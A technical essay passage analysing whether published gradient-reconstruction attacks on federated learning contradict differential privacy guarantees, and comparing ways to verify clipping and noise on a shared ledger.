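DataGuard, a hardware design by Sanjaya and colleagues, clips gradients and adds noise in the processor instead of in software. It marks the result as safe, and only marked data may leave the device. In simulations of four machine-learning processors, it slowed training by less than 0.3%. This would stop a faulty or malicious training program from sending out raw gradients. But the hardware can't detect that ten of the records belong to one patient, so that patient's μ would still be ten times the reported value.

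## Do successful attacks on noisy gradients contradict the guarantee?

Several papers report reconstructing images from gradients that clients had clipped or added noise to, and some conclude that differential privacy doesn't reliably prevent reconstruction. The guarantee limits an attacker's success to Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where κ is the attacker's baseline and μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise. An attack contradicts the guarantee only if it beats that limit against clients who clipped each privacy unit's contribution and added the noise that μ requires. None of the attacks below does so. The most successful one worked against noise about 3,500 times too small to provide the intended ε.

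### Photographs recovered at a stated ε of 10

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on clients that protect their own gradients before uploading them. Each client computes the gradient of a whole batch, clips it to length C = 10 and adds Gaussian noise. The attacker is a malicious server that designs the model and sees a single upload from the victim.

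The server puts extra layers in front of the model and divides weight gradients by bias gradients to recover the layers' input. Clipping shrinks both gradients by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The reconstructions were exact with clipping and no noise.

Noise does interfere with these attacks, because clipping leaves so little signal in each entry of the gradient. An earlier attack of this type needs about 1,024 neurons to separate 16 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so the gradient can have 154 million non-zero entries. If the clipped gradient's length of 10 is spread evenly over them, each entry has a size of about 0.0008, less than half the noise of 0.002 that You and colleagues used. In You and colleagues' design, each photograph affects the gradient of only one neuron, so at most 2.4 million entries are non-zero. Each then has a size of about 0.0064, roughly three times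 the noise.

The design also strengthens the signal by using a ready-made image segmentation model to blank out the background, so that the main subject takes up more of the clipped length. The server measures the noise level from gradient entries that would be exactly zero without noise. It also receives 500 copies of each bias gradient and averages them, which makes the noise in that gradient about 22 times smaller.

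You and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), so each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold smaller error. On ImageNet photographs in batches of 16, their attack scored 28.5 dB. Five earlier attacks scored at most 12.2 dB, and random pixels scored 8.2 dB. The comparison somewhat favors their attack, because they scored it against photographs with the background already blanked out. Their mean squared error for ImageNet, 0.0002, would correspond to 37 dB, not 28.5, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. But the attack scored between 27 and 30 dB on three other image sets, and most of its ImageNet reconstructions showed the main content of the original.

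### The noise behind that ε

You and colleagues set the noise by a formula in use in earlier systems, including NbAFL:

σ = 2cC / (mε)

With c = 1, C = 10, m = 1,000 records and ε = 10, σ is 0.002. The formula assumes a sensitivity of 2C/m, or 0.02, which is too small for a client that clips its whole batch gradient. The upload can change by up to 10 if the client leaves and by up to 20 if one record changes. For one upload, μ is therefore 10 / 0.002 = 5,000 for the client and 20 / 0.002 = 10,000 for a record.

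At μ = 5,000 the theorem does not restrict this attack. A photograph of this size has 150,528 values from 0 to 255, so about 10^362,507 images are possible, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if the attacker considered every possible image equally likely, the theorem's limit on the chance of exact reconstruction would be practically 100%.

The formula also wrongly sets c = 1. The textbook value at δ = 0.01 is 3.1, so the formula gives less than a third of the textbook noise. Even if the sensitivity were 0.02, μ would be 10 and the true ε about 72. The limit would still formally allow the result, because the test photographs came from ImageNet, and an attacker with a list of its roughly 1.3 million training images could pick out the right one almost every time. But the server had no such list, and at μ = 10 an upload can contain at most 72 bits of information about any one photograph, far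 too few to redraw it pixel by pixel. The quality of the reconstructions is therefore further evidence that the sensitivity was much larger than 0.02.

The attack contradicts the stated guarantee. If ε = 10 and δ = 0.01 had been correct, even an attacker with the full ImageNet list could have identified a photograph at most 2.7% of the time. You et al. showed that clients who follow this formula don't get the privacy it is supposed to provide, which matters because other systems use it too. The attack doesn't disprove the theorem, because the clients never met its conditions.

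The chosen δ, 0.01, was also weak. δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, but for a client with 1,000 records, this value is ten times larger than that.

A client that clips its batch gradient to 10 needs noise of about 7 to give one record ε = 10 at δ = 0.01 for a single upload. That noise is roughly 1,100 times the size of the entries that hold the photographs, so a 22-fold gain from averaging wouldn't help much.

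Substituting the formula for σ into μ = C/σ gives μ = mε / (2c) for the client. The clipping bound cancels, which fits the finding that a larger bound didn't improve the reconstructions. Clients with more records get a larger μ because the formula gives them less noise. A client with 1,000 records would have to state an ε of 0.002 to reach μ = 1.

You et al. used ε = 10 because smaller values make models unusable. In the systems they cite, noise at ε = 10 changed the loss by 57% in one case and the accuracy by 24% in another. If those systems set their noise by the same formula, their users lost a lot of accuracy and gained very little formal protection.

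On a ledger, the server would have to put the extra layers into the starting model at full strength, and any reader could then run the attack on every client's published update. You and colleagues suggest that clients could look for malicious layers or vary their clipping bounds, but neither measure limits what a different attack could recover. They also suggest combining noise with secure aggregation, which provides a guarantee if the noise in the sum matches the true sensitivity.

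### Gradients without clipping

*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a threat model in which clients add Gaussian noise to the gradient but don't clip it. The gradient's length has no upper bound, so the noise doesn't guarantee any finite μ. At a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, so an image whose gradient has length 1 would have a μ of 10, and one whose gradient has length 10 would have a μ of 100.

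The attack uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attacker shifts the picture so that its gradient comes closer to the one the client published. Meng and colleagues tested this on a small network with one photograph of a face per gradient. The reconstructions scored 41.1 dB without noise, and the score fell to 28.0 dB at a noise variance of 0.0001, 24.1 dB at 0.001, 15.0 dB at 0.01 and 9.0 dB at 0.1. At a variance of 0.01, the best earlier attack scored 13.9 dB.

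These scores come from the best step of each reconstruction. Quality rises and then falls as the reconstruction begins to fit the noise as well as the image. An attacker who doesn't have the original can't tell when to stop, so the scores overstate what a real attacker would get. The diffusion model was also trained on photographs of faces, which suited the test images.

Denoising with a diffusion model is post-processing, so it can bring an attacker closer to the limit but not past it, although Meng and colleagues describe it as a way around the protection that noise provides. The general information about faces that the model supplies belongs in the baseline κ. If the clients had clipped their gradients and added enough noise, the attack could still produce convincing faces, but they would rarely be the ones in the clients' data.

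The paper also proves lower bounds on the reconstruction error, but they concern the approximation this method makes. Meng and colleagues infer that exact reconstruction is impossible even without noise, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered whole batches exactly from a different kind of network. Such bounds can't replace differential privacy, which covers every possible attack.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, found that PDP-SGD gave no visible protection, although its developers present it as differentially private. Images reconstructed from its gradients were practically identical to those from unprotected training. The researchers see this as a gap between formal guarantees and practical safety.

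The version of PDP-SGD they tested has no differential privacy guarantee at any finite ε, because it neither clips gradients nor adds random noise. Instead, it adds a penalty to the loss, calculated from the squares of the parameters and the inputs. This penalty slightly improved the accuracy of all three classifiers in their tests, as ordinary penalties on large parameters often do.

### A participant who sabotages training

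In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a client that harms the shared model to learn more about the other clients' data. The attacker subtracts one global model from the next to get the average update, then searches for images that would have produced it. It also sends harmful updates, such as its own gradient with the sign reversed, because poorly trained models usually reveal more. In a test with ten clients and no defence, this lowered accuracy on MNIST from 81% to 48%.

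Yue and colleagues used a sound method to add noise. Each client clipped every record's gradient to length 4, then added noise of 3, 5 or 7 times that length to the sum over a batch. The stated ε values are 3.3, 1.7 and 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which correspond to a μ of about 0.78, 0.43 and 0.32 for a single record. An attacker choosing among 10,000 equally likely candidates could then pick the right one at most 0.16%, 0.05% or 0.03% of the time. These limits hold even if a reader can see each client's noisy update, as on a ledger, provided the sampling stays hidden. The attacker in the experiment saw only the average, which also contains the other clients' noise.

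Yue and colleagues found that more noise sometimes improved the reconstructions. During the first 20 rounds, reconstruction error was lower with strong noise than with none, and they conclude that differential privacy can increase leakage. They attribute this to noise slowing training and leaving the model in a state that reveals more.

This doesn't conflict with the guarantee, which compares a noisy run that includes a record with a noisy run that leaves it out. It doesn't cover whether a run with noise reveals more than a run without it. The guarantee holds for any parameters an attacker might produce, so sabotage doesn't weaken it. At μ = 0.78, the whole training run can reveal at most 0.44 bits about any one record, so a lower error under noise probably has little to do with the individual images.

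The error measure that Yue and colleagues use makes it hard to tell whether their attack contradicts the guarantee. They report the root mean square error over all pixels, which for MNIST was 0.29 in the first round without noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an evenly grey picture of average brightness has an error of about 0.31 on MNIST, and the average of all the digits has an error of about 0.26. An attack can therefore reach such scores with blurry, typical digits. Many clients in the experiment also probably held mostly one or two kinds of digit, and a record-level guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from learning what a client's typical digit looks like.

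Yue and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the attacker's error that depends on the noise, but the actual error need not rise or fall with that limit.

Their results on filtering out sabotage suggest a more serious problem for a ledger. Some systems replace the average with a rule such as Krum, which picks the single update closest to the others. Reconstruction from the resulting model was often easier than with plain averaging. Suppose each of the 100 clients in the running example adds noise of 1 and relies on the sum to raise it to 10. If Krum picks the same client in 25 of the 100 rounds, the ledger records 25 of that client's updates with noise of only 1. Those rounds alone give μ = 5, compared with μ = 1 for the sums over all 100 rounds.

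### What a failed attack shows

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier trained with DP-SGD. With gradients clipped to 1.2 and a stated ε of 8, the attack returned only noise. If δ was 1/60,000 (one over the number of MNIST training images), that ε corresponds to a μ of about 1.7 for the whole run. They don't give the noise level, so μ for the single gradient they attacked is unknown.

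At μ = 1.7, an attacker with ten candidates could still be right up to 66% of the time, so the attack's failure doesn't show that short secrets are safe. The attack was also unreliable without any noise. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues started from parameters on which it was known to work, and in other runs it often got stuck or diverged.

Meng and colleagues' results show that a failed attack can be weak evidence of privacy. On a larger network, ResNet-18, their attack scored only 10.8 dB on faces, even though the gradients had no added noise and therefore no formal protection. It scored higher on the small network at a noise variance of 0.01. An attack better suited to ResNet-18 might succeed, and a ledger would still hold the gradients when someone developed one.

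The reconstruction attack by Balle and colleagues failed against DP-SGD even at ε values much larger than those needed to stop an informed adversary from telling whether a record was in the data. But the attack used only finished models. Readers of a ledger have the noisy gradients from every round, and Hayes and colleagues' attacks did much better with those. The failure is therefore weak evidence that updates on a ledger are safe from reconstruction.

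Attackers are also adapting to noise, which hides the batch size from them. Bouros and Liavas found that an attacker can deliberately overestimate the batch size somewhat and discard the poor reconstructions. They also give less weight to neurons with a small bias gradient, because dividing by a small, noisy number produces large errors.

The table compares the attacks for which the clients' clipping and noise give some indication of μ.

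| Attack | What the clients clipped | Noise | μ | Result | Does the limit forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | whole batch gradient, to 10 | 0.002 | 5,000 for one upload | photographs at 28.5 dB | no |
| You and colleagues, if the sensitivity were 0.02 | whole batch gradient, to 10 | 0.002 | 10 for one upload | photographs at 28.5 dB | not for an attacker with the ImageNet list |
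| Meng and colleagues | nothing | 0.1 | no finite value | faces at 15.0 dB | no |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, PDP-SGD | nothing | none | no finite value | digits, as without protection | no |
| Yue and colleagues | each record's gradient, to 4 | 12, 20 or 28 on the sum | 0.78, 0.43 or 0.32 | average error sometimes lower with noise | average error can't show this |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, DP-SGD | each record's gradient, to 1.2 | not given | about 1.7 for the whole run | only noise | attack failed |

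### How an attack could beat the limit

An average error or a decibel score can't be compared directly with the limit, because the limit concerns how often an attack succeeds. Researchers would have to define success, for example as an error below a threshold. They would also have to measure κ, the success rate of the best guess possible without the published updates but with everything else the attacker has, including any generative model. Suppose this guess meets the threshold for 5% of the test images. At μ = 0.78, an attack on the noisy updates can meet it for at most 19% of them. If an attack met it for 40% in a large test, something would be wrong with the stated guarantee.

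A simpler test is possible because, as Balle and colleagues show, an accurate reconstruction also identifies the record. The tester picks two images, flips a coin to choose which one to train on, and runs the attack. The attacker then names whichever image is closer to the reconstruction. With an ordinary distance measure, this answer is correct whenever the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the two images. At μ = 0.78, the attacker can be right at most 78% of the time. Yue and colleagues' attack could be tested this way over many runs.

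When ε is large, a long list of images makes a better test than two, because the limit on how often an attacker can pick the right image from two is close to 100%. For the ε of 10 that You and colleagues state, the limit is 2.7% for a list of 1.3 million photographs, and an attacker with reconstructions as good as theirs would probably pick out the right photograph far more often.

Since the limit is a theorem, an attack can beat it only if one of its conditions fails. The clients may have used the wrong sensitivity, as they did here, or the software may have added too little noise. The attacker may have learned some of the noise or seen another output from the same data, or the testers may have set κ too low. An attack that beats the limit is therefore a good way to find such failures.

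## What would have to be published for the bound to hold, and what does it cost?

The bound on reconstruction holds if noise covers everything on the ledger that depends on private data and attackers can't remove that noise. Three designs can meet this condition. Each client can add the full amount of noise to its own update, each organisation can train on its own records with DP-SGD and publish the result, or the clients can publish only a noisy sum. They differ in whom a client has to trust and how much the noise harms the model.

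### Three designs that meet the conditions

With full noise, each of the 100 clients adds the local noise of 10 from the running example to its clipped update, which keeps μ at 1 after 100 rounds. Each client needs to trust only its own software, but the average update has noise of 1 on every entry.

Record-level training suits organisations with many records. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has 1,000 patients with one record each. In every round, a hospital clips each record's gradient to length 1, sums the gradients, adds noise of 10 and publishes the result. For each record, μ is again 1 after 100 rounds, but the average is now over 100,000 gradients instead of 100 updates, so the noise in it is 0.001. Patients have to trust their own hospital but no other. The guarantee doesn't cover facts about a hospital as a whole, such as how common a disease is among its patients.

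When a noisy sum is published, secure aggregation hides the individual updates, and each client adds only a share of the noise. That share is 1.41 if the clients plan for 50 colluders.

The table compares the designs at μ = 1. The noise figures are standard deviations for each entry of the average, a vector of length at most 1.

| Design | Whom a client must trust | Privacy unit | Noise on the average | What breaks the guarantee |
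|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full noise from every client | nobody else | all of a client's data | 1 | a predictable random seed |
| Record-level DP-SGD at each hospital | nobody else, but patients must trust their hospital | one record | 0.001 | several records for one person |
| Noisy sum that withstands 50 colluders | 49 other clients and the key exchange | all of a client's data | 0.14 | more colluders, missing noise, overlapping sums |

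For the digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, the noise vector in the averaged update has a length of about 89 with full noise, 12.5 with the noisy sum and 0.09 with record-level training. Noise partly cancels over many rounds, but 100 clients are still few for client-level protection. With 10,000 clients, the noise in the average would be 100 times smaller for the noisy sum and ten times smaller for full noise.

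### Checking updates that nobody can read

Participants have a reason to cheat, because less noise gives a better model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a trainer can cheat while claiming compliance. The trainer can skip the clipping, shrink or reuse the noise, draw larger batches than it declares, or protect only some of the training steps. The paper also cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off.

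An organisation that skips its noise exposes only its own data under full noise or record-level training, but in a noisy sum it weakens everyone else's protection. For example, if the clients plan for 50 colluders and 20 of the other 50 add no noise, the noise that the coalition can't remove falls from 10 to 7.7. This raises the limit for an attacker with 10,000 candidates from 0.33% to 0.76%.

Participants in a ledger usually check one another by repeating the computation, but repeating this one requires the private data. If the noisy updates are public, readers can estimate the noise level from the spread of the entries, but they can't tell whether the noise is secret or whether someone else could regenerate it from a known seed. Under secure aggregation, each client's message looks random whatever it contains, so readers can't estimate the noise level from it.

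Tests from outside don't settle the question either. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trainer can hide a back door from any auditor who only submits datasets and inspects the resulting models. The training program checks a fixed place in the dataset for a digital signature and trains without privacy if the signature is valid. Otherwise, it follows the rules. An auditor without the signing key can't produce a valid signature, so the program passes every test. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

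### Proving the clipping and the noise

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the rules without revealing its data. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) achieved this for sums of private values, using noise built from coin flips, but called it "far from clear" how to do the same with Laplace or Gaussian noise. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) reports that this method takes more than 30 minutes to protect a single number under strict privacy (ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰). VDDP's own proofs, for a whole-number version of Laplace noise, are between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster to produce.

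*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to DP-SGD with Gaussian noise. A client first publishes a commitment to its dataset. For each local step, it then proves that the batch came from this dataset, that it computed and clipped each record's gradient correctly, that it added Gaussian noise of the declared size, and that the new parameters follow from the old ones. Each proof incorporates the previous one, so the aggregator checks only one short proof per client before accepting an update. This suits record-level training, because the client adds noise in every step and publishes only the result.

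Checking a proof took 2 to 5 milliseconds, and the final proofs were about 4 kilobytes each. For 100 clients and 100 rounds, they would add about 40 megabytes to a ledger. Producing the proofs took much longer. On one processor core, 20 batches took 53 seconds for a network with 0.1 million parameters, 218 seconds for one with 0.42 million and 86 minutes for one with 11.2 million. At that rate, 100 batches would take each client about seven hours for the largest network. Memory limited the experiments more than time did.

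A valid proof still leaves several gaps:

- **The noise must stay secret.** For federated training, Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the random seed from the training run's identifier, the round, the step and the dataset commitment. A ledger would make all four public. If nothing secret goes into the seed, any reader can regenerate the noise and subtract it. Their protocol for a single trainer does include a secret number, but the client can try many such numbers and keep the one whose noise it prefers. Adding public randomness that appears only after the client has committed would prevent this.
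- **The commitment must hide the data.** The security theorem assumes that it does, but the description of the experiments mentions only hashing each image and its label. Without a secret salt, an informed adversary could test candidate records against the commitment, as with any plain hash.
- **The batches must be random.** The stated ε of 2.92 relies on sampling, but the list of facts that a federated client proves doesn't include random selection. On that list alone, a client could use one patient's record in all 20 batches. At the noise level in the experiments, μ for this patient would be 4.1.
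- **The records must be genuine and distinct.** *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the prover chooses the training data. A hospital could enter one patient's record ten times, clip each copy correctly and still produce a valid proof. A possible remedy is for each person to sign their record, so that the hospital can prove that every record carries a valid signature. The proof would also have to show that no person signed more than one.

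Proofs can't stop collusion, because a client can prove that it generated its noise correctly and then reveal that noise to the other colluders. A noisy sum therefore needs enough extra noise to make up for the noise colluders can subtract, even if every client proves every step.

Bell and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the proofs by changing the training method. Their trainer solves a series of problems with increasingly strong penalties on moving the parameters and adds noise to each solution. Checking that a solution is good enough takes much less work than finding it. For 60,000 images, a laptop verified the privacy of a yes-or-no digit classifier in about three hours, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked nearly every step of DP-SGD. The method works only for convex losses, so it could cover the last layer of a neural network but not the whole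 network. The proofs from their software also convince only the verifier who takes part in the exchange, whereas a ledger needs proofs that any reader can check.

### Proofs about hidden updates

Under secure aggregation, most systems prove only that the length of each hidden update vector is within a fixed bound. In *RoFL* (2021), each client's message for 262,000 parameters was 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the update itself. If 100 clients each stored a message of this size on a ledger in every one of 100 rounds, every participant would have to keep 750 gigabytes.

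*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three message exchanges per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients in an earlier system with similar protection. Its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though the server may collude with some clients. Its experiments assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt, compared with 50 out of 100 in the example above.

A length bound is little evidence that a client added noise. In the running example, a client's share of the noise has length about 89, while its clipped update has length at most 1. A bound on the two together has to allow at least 89, so a client could skip both the noise and the clipping and still pass. The proof has to treat the update and the noise separately. It also has to stop clients from coordinating their noise, as Sun and He point out. If one client adds 3 and its partner adds −3, each value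 may look like a normal draw, but they cancel in the sum.

Filtering out harmful updates can also remove noise. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator excludes updates that point in unusual directions and proves that it applied this rule correctly. The proof hides even the number of rejected clients. If clients in such a system relied on one another's noise and the aggregator rejected 30 of 100, the noise on the sum would fall from 10 to 8.4, and readers couldn't tell. Clients would have to agree in advance on a minimum number of accepted updates and add enough noise for that number.

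### Trusted hardware

Ge and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical for large models, because the overhead can exceed 1,000 times even at 10 million parameters. They use a trusted execution environment instead, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The protected area keeps the model and the random numbers, adds the noise and repeats a random selection of the steps that ordinary graphics processors run. In tests on language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified private training. Running everything inside the protected area took eight to nine times as long.

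The random checks catch frequent cheating, but a trainer who cheats in fewer than 50 steps may escape. In the experiments, such rare cheating gained little accuracy and caused no measurable increase in leakage. But the cheating in these tests was meant to improve accuracy, and a trainer who wanted to expose a particular record might leak more. Clients also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. If someone later extracted the random numbers from the hardware, they could remove the noise from every update on the ledger.

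*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines trusted hardware with audits by clients to guard against a server that invents participants. Some training methods reuse part of their noise across rounds to reduce the total noise. With these methods, a malicious server could repeat a round with a different group of fake clients, work out the earlier noise and recover raw updates. Recording each round's participants on the ledger would at least expose a repeated round.

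### What the noise does to accuracy

Hayes and colleagues also give accuracies for their CIFAR-10 runs, which retrained the last layer of a pretrained network on 500 images. Every step used all 500 images, so each ε corresponds to a known μ. The table adds the limit for an attacker with 10,000 equally likely candidates.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | Limit on reconstruction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
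| 1 | 0.27 | 0.03% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.3% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 10.6 | no useful limit | 91.3% |
| no noise | none | none | 93.9% |

Most of the loss comes between ε = 10 and ε = 1. The dataset is also small, at 500 images, and the same noise would do less harm to an average over more records. Pretraining on public data and keeping most of the network fixed means that fewer parameters need noise and the client has fewer computations to prove.

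Differential privacy can make federated training with few clients fail. In *PRIVACYBENCH*, Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network on brain scans held by three clients. Accuracy was 98% with both ordinary federated learning and secure aggregation, but 13% with differential privacy at ε of 0.5 to 1. On pictures of skin lesions, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 81% to 18%. Training with differential privacy on the brain scans also took 24 times as long as training on one machine.

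These results overstate how much accuracy is generally lost. The brain scans fall into four classes, so 13% accuracy is worse than random guessing, which suggests that training broke down. The three clients also held very different mixes of classes. With only three clients, noise of 10 on the sum leaves 3.3 on the average, compared with 0.1 for 100 clients. Secure aggregation kept its accuracy because it added no noise, but without noise it put no limit on what the published sum could reveal.

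Yıldırım and colleagues got a lower test loss when they encrypted the training and added noise only to the released model than when they added noise to every client's update. A ledger would have to hide every intermediate model to get the same result.

### Setting the noise by risk

A designer can also start from the largest risk they will accept and calculate how much noise it requires. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to recognise whether film reviews were positive, and required that no attacker gain more than 15 percentage points over their baseline. Their bound needed about 20% less noise than an older bound for the same risk, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

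The saving comes from a more exact calculation, so a designer who uses the full trade-off curve already has it. With plain Gaussian noise, keeping the gain to at most 15 points over any baseline means μ = 0.38, or ε of about 1.5. In the running example, that takes noise of 26 instead of 10. This target also limits how well an attacker can tell who took part, because the largest gain over any baseline equals the largest gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate in a test of participation.

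Reducing the noise further requires an assumption about what attackers already know. If the designer assumes at least 10,000 equally likely candidates and accepts a 1% chance of reconstruction, μ can be 1.39, and noise of 7.2 is enough over 100 rounds, while ε = 1 would require noise of 37. But the weaker bound largely gives up protection against learning who took part. At μ = 1.39, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right up to 76% of the time about whether a given client took part, compared with 55% at ε = 1.

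Revealing who is in the training data matters little if participation is already public. Hayes and colleagues give the example of social networks, where membership is usually visible and the secrets are private photos and messages. Hospitals that sign their entries on a ledger also take part publicly. But for the patients of an addiction clinic, being in the training data reveals that they went there.

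Even if participation is public, the reduced noise is enough only for long secrets. Suppose a medical record contains a yes-or-no test result, and an attacker starts with even odds of guessing it. At μ = 1.39 the attacker could guess correctly up to 92% of the time, so the result is less protected than participation itself. The hospitals would therefore have to add enough noise to protect the shortest secret in their records, which is at least as much as they would need to hide who took part.
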